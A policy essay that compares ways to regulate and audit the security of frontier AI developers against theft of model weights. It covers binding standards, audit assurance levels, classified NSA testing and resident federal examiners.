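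The chemical industry, one of those RAND studied, shows how a regime can fail even when its requirements are reasonable. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began to regulate chemical sites that terrorists might attack or steal from. It sorted the riskiest sites into four tiers, set stricter standards for the higher tiers, and required each site to submit a security plan. The department fell so far behind that in 2013 GAO estimated it would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,100 plans waiting. It eventually cleared the backlog, but in July 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority expire, so inspectors could no longer enforce the rules.

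Reviewers in an AI regime would have far fewer security plans to read, perhaps a dozen from developers and some more from the companies that host their models. But each plan would be harder to judge, and a delay would matter more. If a review took a year, open-weight models might catch up with the model before its plan was approved.

Nuclear power offers a better example of verification. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at power plants and staged mock attacks there, so it can see how the guards perform instead of relying on the plants' paperwork.

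Mitch and colleagues also recommend proportionality, which means matching requirements to a company's level of risk and its capacity to meet them. This is easy to apply to most small companies, because their risk and capacity are both low. It is harder to apply to a start-up with a frontier model and hardly any revenue, because its risk is high and its capacity is low. Accepting weaker protection would spare the start-up but leave the public at greater risk, so public money or shared secure sites would help most in such cases.

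### Four ways to organise it

Mitch and colleagues describe three possible compliance regimes for AI and a fourth option with no compliance regime. In their burden ratings, a higher score means a lighter burden. The table reverses this scale to make it easier to read.

| Option | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
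| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other interested groups | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments by Mitch and colleagues, since no such regime for AI existed to measure. They think the choice of option should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and how far market incentives already deal with the danger.

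Binding standards would need an act of Congress. A developer would register its model, assess its own security and submit a plan. The new institute would assign the model to a risk tier, approve or reject the plan, and inspect the site. The developer would report on its risks every quarter, and government hackers would test its defences. A developer that fell short would have to agree on corrections, then face rising penalties, and could eventually have to suspend operations. This is the only option that explicitly requires protection against foreign states.

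The second option relies on the government's buying power. Federal agencies could use a developer's models only after an outside assessor had checked the developer's security, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data and more serious uses. This approach is better suited to protecting customer data than model weights. An agency might use the world's most capable model only to summarise public documents, and the sensitivity of those documents would not reliably indicate what a spy could do with the model. The scheme might also fail to cover a model that the company never sells to the government.

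An industry scheme can work when someone has the power to enforce its rules. Payment card networks, for example, require shops to protect card data, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. Nobody has similar power over frontier developers, except perhaps the cloud and chip companies that supply them, and those companies have little reason to turn away their largest customers. Mitch and colleagues therefore expect an AI consortium to depend on reputation and to set easier standards so that developers will join. However, developers may take rules they helped to write more seriously.

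Under self-regulation, the government would offer companies intelligence, penetration tests and access to its staff-vetting programmes. IAPS's *After Mythos* similarly proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and to data centres that hold their weights, and help them detect threats if they want it. This would give companies some of the classified knowledge they lack. A government could combine such help with binding standards, but separate agencies should probably do the two jobs, because a company may tell an adviser things it would hide from a regulator.

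Whoever sets the standards has to decide how specific to make them. A prescriptive rule, such as requiring a physical security key for every employee, is easy to check but goes out of date. An outcome-based rule, such as requiring defenses that can stop a crime syndicate, lasts longer and lets a developer find cheaper methods, but the inspector has to judge whether an unfamiliar design would work. Mitch and colleagues propose binding standards that combine both types with rules based on each company's assessment of its risks. That is sensible for AI, because experts largely agree about basic protections but disagree about the measures needed against states.

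### Checking security without helping a thief

An outsider who checks a developer's defences has to learn a good deal about them, and a careless audit could leak that information. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving private auditors deep access to confidential information under strict controls. They would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Besides theft, the paper covers misuse, misbehaving models and social harms such as addiction to AI.

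An auditor would normally start with documents such as network diagrams, access logs and a list of every place that holds the weights. Together these would help an attacker plan a theft, so the auditor should read them at the company and take away only conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement, and having an AI system analyse or summarise information too sensitive to share directly. Auditors would need some way to check the system's output, because a company that controlled the system and its inputs could leave out unfavourable information.

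Most security checks don't require access to the weights. To test a bandwidth limit, for example, an auditor can try to send out a large file of random numbers and time the transfer. Testing what a model can do requires running it, but the auditor can send requests to the developer's machines without receiving a copy of the weights.

Interviews help auditors establish whether staff follow the written rules. The log may show two approvals for every copy of the weights, while the engineers admit that the second person always approves without looking. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list friendly conversation among the methods of stealing research secrets, so auditors should ask about security procedures and avoid training methods. Staff will probably answer more frankly without a manager in the room.

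In a penetration test, hackers attack a system with its owner's permission. A developer can plant a decoy file as large as the real weights and challenge them to steal it, which tests the defences without exposing the model. The testers will still know how they got in, so their findings need strong protection until the developer has fixed the flaw.

Penetration tests are much better at finding weaknesses than at proving that a system is secure. If ten independent attacks all fail, a developer can rule out only a success rate above about 26% per attack, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 10% would take 29 failed attacks in a row, or more than seven years of the quarterly exercises that Nevo recommends, and the developer's systems would change many times in that period.

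The testers also have to be as capable as the attacker they imitate. A commercial team can imitate a crime syndicate fairly well, but few people outside government have the tools or legal powers to imitate a foreign intelligence service. If a standard requires protection against states, government hackers will have to do at least some of the testing.

Examiners based at the company can see what happens on an ordinary day, when nobody has prepared for an audit. But they also become insiders. Under the SL5 draft, an employee of the company being examined would have to escort any examiner without the highest clearance. Examiners should have their own clearance and no ability to copy the weights.

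### How much confidence can an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how much trust an audit's conclusions deserve, based on the quality of the evidence. These are separate from RAND's security levels, so an audit with a high assurance level could still find that a company's security is poor.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company.

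The paper recommends AAL-1 for all developers whose systems are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the frontier. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. For weight security, AAL-2 looks like the minimum worth having at the leading companies, because an audit of a single system could easily miss a poorly protected copy elsewhere. Even with AAL-2, a government would depend partly on the company's honesty, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers.

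An audit can also go out of date within days, for example if the developer moves its model weights to a new data centre. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions fail. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as management, review major changes and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. Automatic monitoring needs a connection to the developer's network, so if that network is isolated, the monitoring equipment would have to stay inside it and send very little information out.

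In many industries, the company under audit pays the auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient. The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and wait for a period before moving between audit work and the industry. It describes the need to explore other ways of paying auditors as urgent. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee corporate auditors. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards.

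Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that already assess AI systems, including METR and the testing company UL Solutions, and these organisations would probably gain work from compulsory audits. But the paper describes a real problem. Developers currently have heavy influence over when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the government would choose the auditors. CAISI would license independent verification organisations, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. CAISI could also pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, which would help it hire people who can tell a good auditor from a bad one. It could collect fees from the auditors and the large developers, so Congress should ensure that no developer can influence a decision by withholding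 its fee.

### When one agency sets a secret test

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA sets the classified hacking standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no technically qualified outsider can catch a mistake. If the benchmark measured the wrong skills, or the agency misread a result, the developer would have little basis for disputing the decision and the public would never know.

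There is a good case for classifying the test itself, partly to stop developers from training their models on the tasks. Realistic tasks might also draw on unfixed software flaws or the NSA's own hacking methods, and publishing those would help the attackers the policy is meant to stop. Even publishing a precise threshold could indicate to a rival state which abilities the American government fears most.

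People with security clearances can check classified work, so a single agency doesn't have to do everything. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities and specialists, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts.

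The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. They have working relationships with the agencies whose test they would check, and the NSA sponsors one of the proposed centres, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They might catch a technical error and still hesitate to contradict a major customer. Letting them report disagreements to Congress in a classified annex would help.

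The government could also reveal roughly where the threshold lies by announcing whether a few well-known open-weight models fall above or below it. Developers could then compare their own models with these examples without seeing the tasks.

Classification is harder to defend for the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models. The Federation notes that no established criteria exist for choosing them, and wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Rules for choosing a power company or a hospital network would give an attacker little help. Without published rules, a rejected company can't tell whether it fell short or lacked political connections. Congressional Democrats were still pressing the White House about the framework in early October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

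### Federal examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short American policy document from November 2026, proposes a published scale and permanent government inspectors. It is unsigned and names no sponsor, so readers can't tell who would be ready to enact it.

The first part is a hazard scale. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. The scale is modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear sites and on biosafety levels, which set the precautions laboratories must take with different germs.

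A common scale would fix one of the clearest problems with the companies' own policies, which would give the same model different protection depending on who built it. The scale should let officials lower a model's level as well as raise it, because the value of stealing a model falls when an open-weight model catches up, whereas a germ's danger changes slowly. Six months is probably enough time to agree on levels of danger and basic safeguards, but it is very unlikely to be enough to settle which measures would stop a state from stealing a model.

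Under the second part, a dedicated team of federal examiners would work at each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether the safeguards match the danger and protect the model from theft and misuse. Their role would be limited to national security, excluding content moderation and business decisions. The document compares the examiners to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories.

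The main advantage of having examiners at a company is early access. Examiners at OpenAI might have questioned the decision to let the ExploitGym test continue in June 2026, but only if they had seen the security alert. They would therefore need direct access to security logs rather than briefings from managers.

Examiners also need to get companies to fix the problems they find, as banking shows. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Examiners who spend years at one company may also come to see things its way, or hope to work there. Rotating them regularly would reduce this danger, but would expose the company's secrets to more people.

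The number of examiners could be small. Placing ten at each of 12 companies would cost $36 million a year, assuming $300,000 per examiner, which is about a third of what the June draft would give CAISI. Finding 120 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them, because most candidates already work for the developers or for security firms that serve the developers.

The third part covers high-risk military and intelligence uses. Contractors would have to assess and independently test AI systems before deployment, and disclose known risks and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a danger could face civil liability for the harm. The document says current protections for defence contractors may prevent such liability. The change would discourage concealment, but it has little to do with theft and could just as well be a separate law.

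### Can voluntary checks work?

A voluntary scheme can start without waiting for Congress, and officials can easily change it as they learn more. Companies may also speak more openly when an admission won't lead to a fine. These advantages matter while nobody knows exactly what the stricter security levels require. OpenAI's June blueprint would give a federal evaluator a role in checking models but, as Khan points out, no power to block a release.

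A company or government can withdraw access to a model when a check becomes inconvenient. When the White House asked developers to hold models back from British testers, for example, Britain had no legal power to insist on access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of independent verification of safety claims, and of a power to stop dangerous work.

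Pressure for mandatory checks also grew in the United States that autumn. In a September letter to Senate leaders, groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell introduced a six-point plan to regulate frontier AI that calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026).

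Compulsory checks are the better choice for the handful of companies whose models a foreign state would want to steal, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. With only about a dozen developers covered, there is much less reason for the usual worry that mandatory inspection will overwhelm small firms and inspectors. Licensed private auditors could do most of the routine work, government hackers could run the tests that imitate attacks by states, and a few resident examiners could work at the companies with the most advanced models.

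Someone would still need the power to act on what inspectors find. A developer should have a deadline for closing any serious security gap, and an official should be able to restrict work on the model if the developer misses it. The developer should also be able to appeal quickly to a judge with the clearance to see the evidence, because a mistaken order could take months off a lead that is only a few months long.
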